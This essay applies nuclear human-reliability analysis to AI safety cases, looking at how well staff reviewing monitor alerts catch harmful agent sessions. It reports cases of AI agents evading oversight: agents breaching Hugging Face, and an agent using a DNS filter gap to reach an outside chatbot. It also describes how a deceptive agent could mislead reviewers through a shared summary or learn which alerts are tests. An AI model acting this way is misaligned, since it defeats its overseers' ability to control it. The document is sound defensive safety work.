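Suppose two reviewers each miss 1% of dangerous sessions. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1 in 10,000 dangerous sessions (0.01 × 0.01). Swain and Guttmann describe such independence between a worker and a checker as "most unusual".

THERP therefore assigns the second reviewer a higher error probability if the first has failed. In the table, N is the second reviewer's basic error probability, which is her chance of failing when the task is considered alone.

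| Level of dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses, given that the first has | Value when N = 1% | Missed by both, per 100,000 dangerous sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% | 60 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% | 151 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% | 505 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1,000 |

Under high dependence, about 0.5% of dangerous sessions get past both reviewers, about fifty times as many as if the reviewers were independent. The second reviewer roughly halves the miss rate, whereas multiplying the two reviewers' individual miss rates would imply a hundredfold reduction.

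Each formula moves the second person's chance of failure from N towards certainty, by a twentieth of the distance for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and half for high. Swain and Guttmann chose these fractions by judgement. They rejected a logarithmic scale because it gave unrealistically low rates of joint failure, and an equally divided scale because it raised the result too much even for "low" dependence. They called their values interim and doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem. They advised analysts to use real data on dependence wherever they have any.

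Hospital data suggest that the dependence between two people's errors can be at least as strong as "high dependence" assumes. At that level, a second nurse would catch about half of the first nurse's errors, but in the classic comparison a second nurse cut errors by only 29%.

#### Reviewers who read the same summary

To choose a level of dependence, the analyst considers how close the two tasks are in time and place, and how similar the people are in status and training. Swain and Guttmann give the example of someone checking his own tax return. If he adds up a column again in the same direction, he is likely to repeat his mistake, so they assume high dependence. Adding it in the opposite direction lowers the dependence. Waiting a day makes the arithmetic practically independent, but if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, he will probably misunderstand it again.

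In another example from Swain and Guttmann, a technician sets up test equipment and uses it to calibrate three instruments. If he miscalibrated each one independently 1% of the time, he would get all three wrong once in a million. But a faulty set-up, which also happens 1% of the time, affects all three. Swain and Guttmann estimated that he would become suspicious at the second instrument 90% of the time, and would not become suspicious at all the other 10%. All three instruments therefore end up wrong about once in a thousand times (0.01 × 0.1).

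An AI-written summary can act like the faulty test equipment. Suppose two reviewers each miss 1% of dangerous sessions, and half of those misses happen because the summary they share leaves out the harmful action. Both reviewers then miss the same 0.5% of dangerous sessions. Even if their other mistakes are independent, the total that both miss is just over 0.5%, almost exactly the figure for high dependence. A third reviewer with the same summary would hardly help, but THERP would still halve the rate again because its formulas account only for the immediately preceding failure.

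The developer could instead ask the second reviewer to read the transcript before the summary. If this reduced the dependence from high to low, both reviewers would miss 60 sessions in 100,000 rather than 505. Training that halved each reviewer's own miss rate but left the dependence high would reduce the number only to about 251.

Newer guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks more closely at causes. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, ask how the first failure changes the conditions for the second. They distinguish three types of dependence, all of which could affect people who review alerts:

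- Cognitive dependence comes from shared information or a shared understanding of the situation, such as the same misleading summary.
- Consequential dependence arises when the first failure makes the next task harder. A reviewer who wrongly marks an alert as harmless may leave her colleague too little time to stop the agent.
- Resource-sharing dependence arises when two people need the same limited resource, such as the one security lead who can approve a shutdown.

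ONR also considers dependence between people and machines. Operators may trust an automatic safeguard so much that they no longer do their own task reliably. A reviewer who assumes that the monitor would have given a serious attack a higher score is over-relying on the monitor in the same way.

ONR also expects analysts to limit the total credit they give a sequence of human actions, because overwork or a poor safety culture can affect everyone at once. Its inspectors look harder at any claim that people, alone or together, fail less than once in 100,000 times. A developer that multiplied the 1% miss rates of three reviewers would get a combined rate of one in a million, a tenth of that threshold.

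### The simulator test in Halden

Analysts had used such methods for decades before anyone tested their predictions on a large scale against the performance of operating crews. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes the first such test, which involved organisations from ten countries. Fourteen licensed crews responded to simulated accidents in a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts, using various methods, produced 14 sets of predictions about how likely the crews were to fail at each of 15 actions.

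The crews did not know in advance what would happen. The staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions, and the assessors evaluated the predictions before learning how the crews had done.

The two kinds of accident were a burst tube in a steam generator and a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, each with a standard and a more complicated version. In the complicated tube accident, the radiation readings that normally help identify the damaged generator had failed, and seven of the 14 crews did not identify and isolate the generator as required.

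The predictions varied widely even though every team had the same detailed description. After the assessors excluded the highest and lowest estimates for each action, the rest still differed by a factor of ten or slightly more in the water-supply accidents. In the tube accidents, they typically differed by a factor of a hundred, so one team could put the chance of failure at one in ten where another put it at one in a thousand.

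Many estimates were too optimistic about the hardest actions. One team estimated a 2.5% chance of failure for an action at which every crew failed. It left diagnosis out of its calculation because it assumed that crews who had entered the right emergency procedure had already diagnosed the problem. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it assumed that an engineer who had opened the right alert had understood it.

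No method was consistently cautious or optimistic, so a developer can't ensure a cautious estimate by choosing a method known for pessimism. Taken together, the predictions mostly matched the order of difficulty that the assessors observed, though many individual analyses misordered the actions.

#### A second chance with new information

The water-supply accident was also a small test of dependence. In the complicated version, two of the three water-level readings were wrong, which hid the sign that crews should switch to an emergency method of cooling. Seven of ten crews had not switched by the time the steam generators boiled dry, but all seven then did so in time to prevent damage to the reactor core.

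Most teams had expected the first failure to make the second much more likely, and one estimated a 31% chance of a second failure. The NRC concluded that the teams had focused too much on fixed facts, such as whether the same crew was using the same procedure, and too little on the new information crews receive as an accident develops.

Seven crews are too few to establish how strong the dependence was. If a crew that had failed once had a 50% chance of failing again, as under high dependence, all seven crews would succeed less than 1% of the time. If the chance were 15%, as under moderate dependence, all seven would succeed about 32% of the time. The result is therefore evidence against high dependence in this accident but is compatible with moderate dependence. The crews also had better information on their second attempt, whereas a second reviewer given the same summary as the first does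 not.

The small number of crews limits the comparison. The NRC calculated that zero failures among 14 crews is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 13%. The simulator runs could show that an estimate for a difficult action was far too optimistic, but they could not confirm that people fail at an easy action only once in a thousand attempts.

### The dispute over error probabilities

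Resilience engineers object to the very idea of a human error probability. If success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments, as FRAM assumes, error is not a separate process with its own rate. A base probability for "fails to check" does not explain why the intensive-care nurses checked some infusions thoroughly and others only briefly.

The critics also object to treating people as parts that break. Swain and Guttmann's handbook has a section called "The Human as a System Component". An analysis that treats people this way can count the ways an operator might fail but gives little attention to the problems she prevents. Kichline and colleagues confirm that this asymmetry persists in how analysts treat dependence between actions. Analysts currently raise the estimated chance of a later error after a failure but do not lower it after a success.

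The Halden results support part of this criticism. Crews with the same emergency procedures responded quite differently, but most of the methods assumed a typical crew. ONR also warns that research has invalidated at least two curves that predict reliability from the time available to respond.

Practitioners can reply that good analysis already accounts for the circumstances. ONR wants a study of the task before anyone calculates a probability, and it accepts that some safety cases need no probabilities. Swain and Guttmann offered their figures for comparing the merits of different equipment and procedures, and for rough comparisons between plants. NRC concluded from the Halden study that the methods can predict how crews perform but need important improvements.

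A safety case that relies on a reviewer but gives no failure rate for her may in effect assume she never fails. Making even a rough estimate prompts people to ask what would make her fail and whether her colleague would fail for the same reason.

The Halden evidence supports using these methods to find weak points and compare arrangements, but counts against treating their estimates as measurements of risk. If a developer needed its reviewers to miss no more than 1% of attacks, one competent team might estimate a miss rate of 0.1% and another 10%, so whether the safety case passed would depend on which team the developer had hired.

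### What AI developers lack

Nuclear analysts get these uncertain results under better conditions than any AI developer has, because the tasks they study are fairly stable. Bell and Swain assume that staff are qualified and have done their present job for at least six months, and that the plant is running normally unless the analyst adjusts for other conditions. An AI company may replace the agent, the monitor and the alert software within six months, so even its most senior engineer may be new to the task.

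Reactor crews can also practise in a simulator that behaves much like their plant. Engineers understand how a burst tube affects pressure and temperature, so they can reproduce the accident and know the right response. An AI developer could build a copy of its alert system and replay old sessions in it. But the developer does not know what a serious attempt at sabotage by a future model would look like, so it can't be sure its staff are practising for the right emergency.

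The nuclear industry has collected data on human error for decades, though less than its tables of probabilities might suggest. AI developers have no comparable tables for people who review agents. Borrowing the nuclear figures would be hard to defend. ONR accepts a probability from a database only if the company shows that the circumstances are similar enough, and reading a gauge has little in common with judging whether an agent had a good reason to open a password file.

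Developers can measure their own staff's miss rates by planting test alerts. Measuring dependence between reviewers this way takes far more tests, because only the alerts that the first reviewer misses can show whether the second would miss them too. If the first reviewer misses 1% of planted alerts, 300 alerts would yield about three misses, too few to distinguish moderate dependence from high.

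THERP also excludes deliberate harm, such as sabotage. Bell and Swain assume that everyone at the plant is acting in what they believe to be its best interests. Unlike a faulty pump, an AI agent could choose when to fail and may write the explanation that both reviewers read. If it were trying to deceive them, it could give both the same reason to approve. The only safe assumption would then be complete dependence between the reviewers, so the safety case could take no credit for the second one.

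## How a safety case can state, support and maintain a claim about a human step

A developer that claims no risk reduction from a second reviewer has other options for the human steps in its safety case. It can claim as much risk reduction as its own measurements support, replace a step with an automatic default that makes the system safe when nobody acts, or accept the step provisionally while it collects evidence. It may use different options at different points in one alert procedure.

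| Treatment | When it fits | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | Nobody has measured the step, tests show that it fails, or an agent could choose when to exploit it | Employees approve an agent's commands one by one | Managers neglect a step that no longer counts |
| Limited credit, backed by measurement | The step happens often enough to test, and working conditions are fairly stable | An engineer reads alerts from a familiar monitor | Conditions change after the test |
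| Automatic safe default | Harm can happen faster than people respond, and stopping does little damage | A run pauses when nobody answers an urgent alert | The automatic part fails, or someone restarts the run too soon |
| Provisional acceptance, with indicators and an expiry condition | The step is new, other safeguards limit the harm, and evidence will come quickly | Engineers start reading alerts from a new monitor | The company keeps renewing it |

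A developer can keep a human step while giving it no credit in the safety case. Employees can go on approving an agent's commands, and they may occasionally catch something, but the rest of the case has to be strong enough without them. Giving the step no credit is the natural starting point because the developer has the burden of proof. Someone should still be responsible for the step. Otherwise, as ONR warns, the company may stop trying to improve it.

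Limited credit for a human step should be based on the low end of the developer's measurements and apply only to the conditions tested. A company that tested its engineers only on weekday afternoons has no evidence of how they perform at two in the morning, so its safety case should not yet give the night shift any credit.

An automatic default works only where stopping is safe. Pausing a training run wastes time and computing power, which a company can tolerate. Pausing an agent halfway through repairing a live database might leave it unusable, so the developer would first have to build a way to restore the earlier version. People still have to decide when a paused run may restart.

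Provisional acceptance is for steps that a developer needs before it can have evidence about them. For example, a company that has just installed a monitor can't yet know how well people read its alerts. A few weeks of uncertainty may be tolerable if the agents can damage only work that the company can restore from a backup. If the agents could copy the model's weights to an outside server, nobody could undo the harm, so the company should use an automatic default until it has measurements.

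### Stopping harmful sessions in time

Take the claim that staff stop harmful agent sessions in time. All the figures here are illustrative. Monitoring covers 95% of sessions, the monitors flag 90% of the harmful sessions they cover, and 99% of stop orders take effect. If staff read every alert in time and judge it correctly, the share of harmful sessions they stop is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 84.6%

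If they read 80% of alerts in time and judge 70% of those correctly, the share is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.99 = 47.4%

The table follows 1,000 harmful sessions through the second calculation.

| Stage | Sessions lost here | Sessions left |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring covers 95% | 50 | 950 |
| Monitors flag 90% | 95 | 855 |
| Staff read 80% of alerts in time | 171 | 684 |
| Staff judge 70% correctly | 205 | 479 |
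| 99% of stop orders work | 5 | 474 |

The two human steps account for 376 of the 526 sessions that nobody stops. Perfect monitoring and stop orders would raise the share of sessions stopped to only 56%. Improving judgement alone from 70% to 90% would raise it to 60.9%.

Each percentage applies only to sessions that got through the stage before it. The 70% therefore has to be measured on alerts that staff read in time during an ordinary shift, not in a quiet training room, where the score could be much higher.

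Suppose the company adds an automatic default that pauses any session whose alert nobody has read by the deadline. By the same arithmetic, nearly all of the 171 sessions with unread alerts would stop, and the total share stopped would rise to 64.3%. Someone must then review the paused sessions before restarting them. If 30% of those reviews are also wrong, the share that stays stopped is 59.3%. The default solves the lateness problem, but a reviewer who misunderstands an attack can still let it continue.

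### Rewriting the claim

A safety case might express all of this as "Staff monitor agents and promptly stop any that behave harmfully." Nobody could show that this sentence is false, because it doesn't specify which staff, which agents or how promptly. The version below uses the same invented company.

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Actor | The on-call security engineer, or a named deputy if she has not responded within five minutes. Either may pause a session without asking anyone. |
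| Scope | Every agent session that uses tools in the research cluster, at all hours |
| Deadline | She pauses the session within 15 minutes of an urgent alert, unless she has written down why the alert is false. |
| Amount claimed | Engineers order a pause in time for at least 48% of the harmful sessions that raise an urgent alert. |
| Evidence | 120 planted alerts over the past six months, spread across all shifts. Engineers ordered a pause in time for 67 of them. |
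| Defeaters | Engineers recognise planted alerts. Real attacks are harder to spot than planted ones. Engineers expect trouble if they stop a valuable run. Some attacks do their damage within 15 minutes. |
| Trigger for withdrawal | Engineers catch six or fewer of the 20 alerts planted in a month, a real harmful session runs past the deadline, or the company changes the agent's model, the monitor or the night rota. |
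| What happens on withdrawal | Every urgent alert pauses the session automatically until the company has new evidence. |

The engineers caught 56% of the planted alerts, as expected if they read 80% in time and judged 70% of those correctly. But with only 120 alerts, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 48%, so the company claims that figure. Combined with the figures for monitoring and stop orders, this supports a claim that the company stops about 41% of harmful sessions, compared with 47.4% in the original calculation.

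Few companies would want to publish that number. But if a safety case credits staff with 41%, its writers must address the other 59%, perhaps by restricting what the agents can reach. Readers are likely to assume the figure is close to 100% if the safety case says only "promptly".

The safety case also needs to justify the deadline. Fifteen minutes is enough only if serious harm takes longer than that plus the time the monitor needs to raise the alert. If an agent could copy the company's passwords in two minutes, an engineer could meet this deadline every time without preventing the theft.

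The trigger should be sensitive enough to detect a real decline without going off every few weeks by chance. If engineers still catch 56% of planted alerts, they will catch six or fewer out of 20 in about 1.7% of months, or roughly once in five years. If their true rate has fallen to 30%, they will catch six or fewer in 61% of months, so the company has an 85% chance of detecting the decline within two months.

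### Keeping the claim up to date

In safety engineering, a dynamic safety case is one that its owners update using operating data. The updates rely on measurements called safety performance indicators, each with a threshold beyond which a particular claim no longer holds. If average response time is an indicator with a threshold of thirteen minutes, the company decides beforehand what it will do when the average reaches thirteen. An ordinary dashboard might show the average rising from nine minutes to twelve without requiring anyone to act.

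The monthly score on planted alerts is one such indicator, but it reveals a decline only after people have started missing alerts. The number of alerts per engineer per shift may rise weeks earlier. The company could also count how often a session pauses because nobody answered, which would show whether the automatic default has become the normal way of handling alerts. A high share of restarts within a few minutes of a pause would suggest that engineers are restarting sessions without checking them properly.

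Feakins and colleagues point out that established industries already expect this kind of upkeep, and that the safety researcher Tim Kelly criticised neglected safety cases as "shelf-ware" in 2008. They also dispute a suggestion in the AI literature that arguments about organisational culture matter only for less capable systems. They argue that a sound organisation matters more when a system is more capable and opaque. The worked claim supports their view, since its weakest figures describe people and depend on staffing, workload and what happens to an engineer who stops a run by mistake.

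An expiry date is useful even with good indicators, because indicators only catch the problems that someone thought to measure. The date should reflect how fast the work changes. If a company replaces its monitor every few months, last year's evidence describes a job that no longer exists. A late renewal slows the company's research programme if the credit falls to zero on the expiry date, but has no consequence for the company if the old credit continues until someone objects.

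### Oversight without the power to stop

Companies often use "human oversight" for two different activities, which Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* as control and oversight. Control happens before or during an operation and prevents failures. Oversight detects failures, corrects them or gives people incentives to avoid future ones, and it mostly happens afterwards or at the level of management. Oversight can prevent harm only if it can trigger some form of control. An engineer who reads alerts but cannot pause a session is therefore providing only oversight.

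Manheim and Homewood are sceptical of many arrangements with a "human in the loop". Sometimes a company includes a person only to approve what the machine has already decided, which makes an automated process look as if it involves human judgement. They accept that a good design can involve real human judgement, but want "a substantive argument that the system as constructed accomplishes this".

Manheim and Homewood propose that organisations document how they supervise each AI system and make that documentation part of their risk management. The documentation should specify the method of supervision, its goals and how the method achieves them. They also outline a maturity model, based on one Microsoft made for responsible AI, which grades how well developed an organisation's supervision is.

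Part of making a safety case is deciding where the system's boundary lies. In one example, managers can describe an automated production line with a human quality inspector either as two systems or as one system that includes a person. Their choice can affect how they run it. If they test the line and the inspector separately, both may pass even though the line produces goods faster than anyone can inspect them. An AI company that tests its monitor and its engineers separately could make the same mistake.

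Manheim and Homewood also require overseers to understand the system well enough to notice a failure. In the worked claim, this means recording what the engineer can see when an alert arrives, such as the full transcript or only a summary. Good documentation makes a step testable, but a safety case should not treat a high maturity grade as evidence that reviewers catch attacks, because a company could earn that grade while its reviewers miss half of them.

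### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines for its own safety cases, on 28 September 2026, two months after its agents' breach of Hugging Face became public. The guidelines call for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Still, by covering training, the guidelines partly address Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI safety cases concentrate on deployment.

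*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed Chinese account by 卜, says that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice internally. The table covers those that most affect human steps.

| Guideline | Effect on human steps | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Another staff member writes a challenge to the safety case, and the training team responds | Adds a challenge and a response | Runs or safeguards that changed because of a challenge |
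| Each senior reviewer can veto the run | Adds a decision for each reviewer | Runs that a reviewer refused or delayed |
| A run pauses if nobody acknowledges a priority alert by the deadline | Removes the need for a person to stop an unattended run | Planted alerts that testers deliberately leave unanswered |
| Auditors get enough access to check the safety case | Adds an outside check | Errors that auditors found, and requests the company refused |
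| The company pauses all related runs if a new problem could invalidate the safety case | Adds a step, since someone has to see the connection | Time from finding a flaw to pausing the runs |

Only the automatic pause takes work away from people. The other guidelines may be worth having, but each adds another human step that the safety case must support with evidence.

The written challenge resembles the counter-cases that outside reviewers wrote about DeepMind's argument, and the challenger must also estimate the risk independently. Her position is harder than theirs because she works for the company whose training run she is criticising. If a challenge leads to no changes, the safety case might have been excellent, or the challenger might have been too polite to criticise it fully. After a dozen such challenges, the second explanation becomes more likely.

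The vetoes belong to the head of research or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. They give these senior people the authority to act on a danger they see, but people below them still lack it. The employees who warned OpenAI's executives before the breach would still have had to persuade a veto holder. Three vetoes also provide less protection than three independent checks would, because the veto holders read the same safety case and work to the same release schedule.

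OpenAI also holds the senior leader of each run responsible for the safety case and for responding to incidents, and considers this in performance reviews. That gives the leader a reason to care about safety, but it could also lead her to prefer that staff describe an incident as a minor anomaly. The company should therefore count incidents in a way that she does not control.

#### An acknowledged alert that stopped nothing

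Eight days before OpenAI published the guidelines, an incident with one of its agents tested the automatic pause. During a training task, the agent found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used the gap to send a question to a chatbot outside the company. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

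After an alert, a run should pause unless someone has explained in writing why it may continue. A rule that pauses runs when nobody acknowledges an alert would not have helped, because somebody had acknowledged this one, which showed only that a person had seen it.

OpenAI's 30-minute limit for highest-priority alerts was better in this respect because it called on staff to pause the activity unless they could conclusively rule out a real problem. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the limit in August. If the alert of 20 September was in that category, the response took about five times as long as the rule allowed. The written procedure was only a month old, and many people at the company must have known why it existed.

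The episode also shows that a developer has to test an automatic default like any other safeguard. Staff who believe that the system will stop a dangerous run by itself may feel less urgency about stopping it, so if the default fails, the human backup may also be slower. TechSpot does not explain why the person who acknowledged the alert did not act sooner.

#### What OpenAI reported in November

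By November OpenAI had rebuilt the way it stops a run. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), it works like this:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it either raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
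2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If someone or something has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a temporary store of past permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns. This arrangement covered all of OpenAI's frontier research workloads when the company announced it.

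This fully meets the definition of an automatic safe default, because the agents also stop if the safeguard itself fails. However, a fault in one service can now halt frontier research across the company, and engineers with a deadline may ask for a way to bypass the safeguard. If OpenAI creates an override, the decision to use it will be a new human step that the safety case has to cover.

A week later, on 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out its safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that Control Room works at the infrastructure level, so a stop no longer depends on each researcher having written a stop function into a program. If monitors detect that a model in the research environment has reached the internet, the system pages the security team and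 stops the work automatically. OpenAI also said it now monitors all output from frontier models in research and internal use. In August it had required such monitoring only for some kinds of work, and estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

In the worked claim, these reforms improve the figures for coverage and stop orders, which were already the highest. They affect the human figures only where the monitors pause a job without waiting for anyone. For other alerts, OpenAI's August targets allowed up to 30 minutes to issue the alert after the monitoring system surfaced the activity, and up to another 30 for people to rule out a false alarm. The 35 seconds adds about 1% to that hour.

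Safety depends more on people again once a model leaves the research environment. 日本時事新聞 reports that models in internal use can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, and that the company describes this as a large change in risk. At that stage OpenAI relies less on isolation, and it generally requires employees who use its coding agent to turn on a system that judges risky actions and refers them back to the user. The user's decision is a human step, much like answering the permission prompts that most people approve.

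OpenAI has also proposed that competing developers be required to show that their safeguards are adequate before their models cross agreed thresholds, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify how a developer would pass the check. For human steps, a sensible pass mark would be a catch rate on planted problems, measured under staff's normal working conditions.

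### What the law requires as evidence

Since the start of 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune that companies are free to write whatever rules they like.

A legal duty to follow a published rule makes the rule slightly better evidence of what a company does, because breaking it now has legal consequences. The duty also gives companies a reason to write vague rules. A developer that promises to review urgent alerts within 15 minutes breaks its framework whenever an engineer takes 20, while one that promises "timely review" can probably defend almost any response time. A regulator who wanted precise claims would have to ask for them, since the law does not set the rate at which staff must catch problems.

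The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it send regulators a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. Such a report comes close to a safety case that states when it should be withdrawn. The Code does not require planted tests of the people who read alerts, so a company could support the human part of its justification with little more than a description of its procedure.

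Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that, under the EU rules, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update these reports. It must also revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Both triggers concern the model, which would stay the same if a company halved its night shift or doubled the alerts each engineer has to read. The human step could then stop working months before the next review.

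OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of rules. The framework applies to models the company has released, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, with respect to the risk that they get around oversight. Many of the human steps in a safety case for internal deployment may therefore fall outside it.

#### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026 by not following this framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI committed in May to assess each new model and give it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The published documents for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July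 and GPT-6 Astra in September contain no tiers.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. It did assess the models under the older framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. The Midas Project objects that the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the risk that the Hugging Face breach had just illustrated.

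OpenAI's staff may have made the assessment and kept the result inside the company, so a tier missing from a public document does not prove that nobody made it. But OpenAI has not shown that they did, and its reply, as Forlini reports it, does not directly address the missing tiers. The complaint is a critic's allegation, and whether OpenAI broke the law depends partly on whether the framework required it to publish the tiers.

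Outsiders noticed this gap because the step should have been recorded in a public document. If an engineer at the same company ignores an alert, no outsider will notice. Enforcement through public frameworks will therefore tend to detect missing documents before skipped work.

### Objections

When a measure affects people's careers, they have an incentive to improve the number by the easiest route. In the worked claim, managers could raise the monitor's threshold so that it flags only 60% of harmful sessions. With fewer alerts, engineers might read 95% of them in time, up from 80%. The human indicator would improve, but the company would stop only 37.5% of harmful sessions, down from 47.4%. The best protection is to measure the whole chain by planting harmful sessions upstream of the monitor and counting how many end in a pause. The people who choose the planted sessions should have nothing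 to gain from a good score.

A detailed safety case could help an attacker choose when to act by revealing the deadline, the monitor's blind spots and how many people work at night. To limit this risk, the company can publish the claim and its overall result, and show the rest only to auditors and regulators. METR has already read unredacted risk reports on this basis. The company should also keep these details from its own AI agents, which is harder than leaving them out of a public document. OpenAI's internally deployed models, for example, can read Slack and source code. If staff arrange the planted tests in a Slack channel, an agent might find out which alerts are tests and which nights have no deputy.

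Resilience engineers would argue that strict enforcement can stop people from adapting when a procedure does not fit. The rewritten claim allows for this by requiring a pause within 15 minutes without prescribing how to achieve it. Companies should also forgive mistaken pauses, because an engineer who got into trouble for one will hesitate to pause again. Engineers should have less discretion over restarting a run, because a mistaken restart lets the agent carry on with whatever it was doing, while a mistaken pause loses the company some hours of research.

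The objection to safety cases with the most historical support is that they turn into paperwork. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. It left about 40% of the hazards "open" and a further 30% or so "unclassified". He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, which reduced the safety case to documenting that belief.

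An AI company could make the same assumption about its staff. If no agent has ever caused a disaster there, people will find it easy to believe that the reviewers are good at their job and write a safety case around that belief.

Haddon-Cave recommended replacing safety cases with shorter "risk cases" focused on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. They also discuss a related criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is what a safety case is for. That is true of a good safety case, but owners can wrongly believe theirs is good, as the Nimrod's owners presumably did.

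A reviewer can look for signs that a safety case is only paperwork without settling that dispute. She can ask when a claim last failed, what the company did that day, and whether any run stopped as a result. If every claim about staff has passed every review for two years, through several new models and a tripling of alerts, she should suspect that nobody has been testing the claims.
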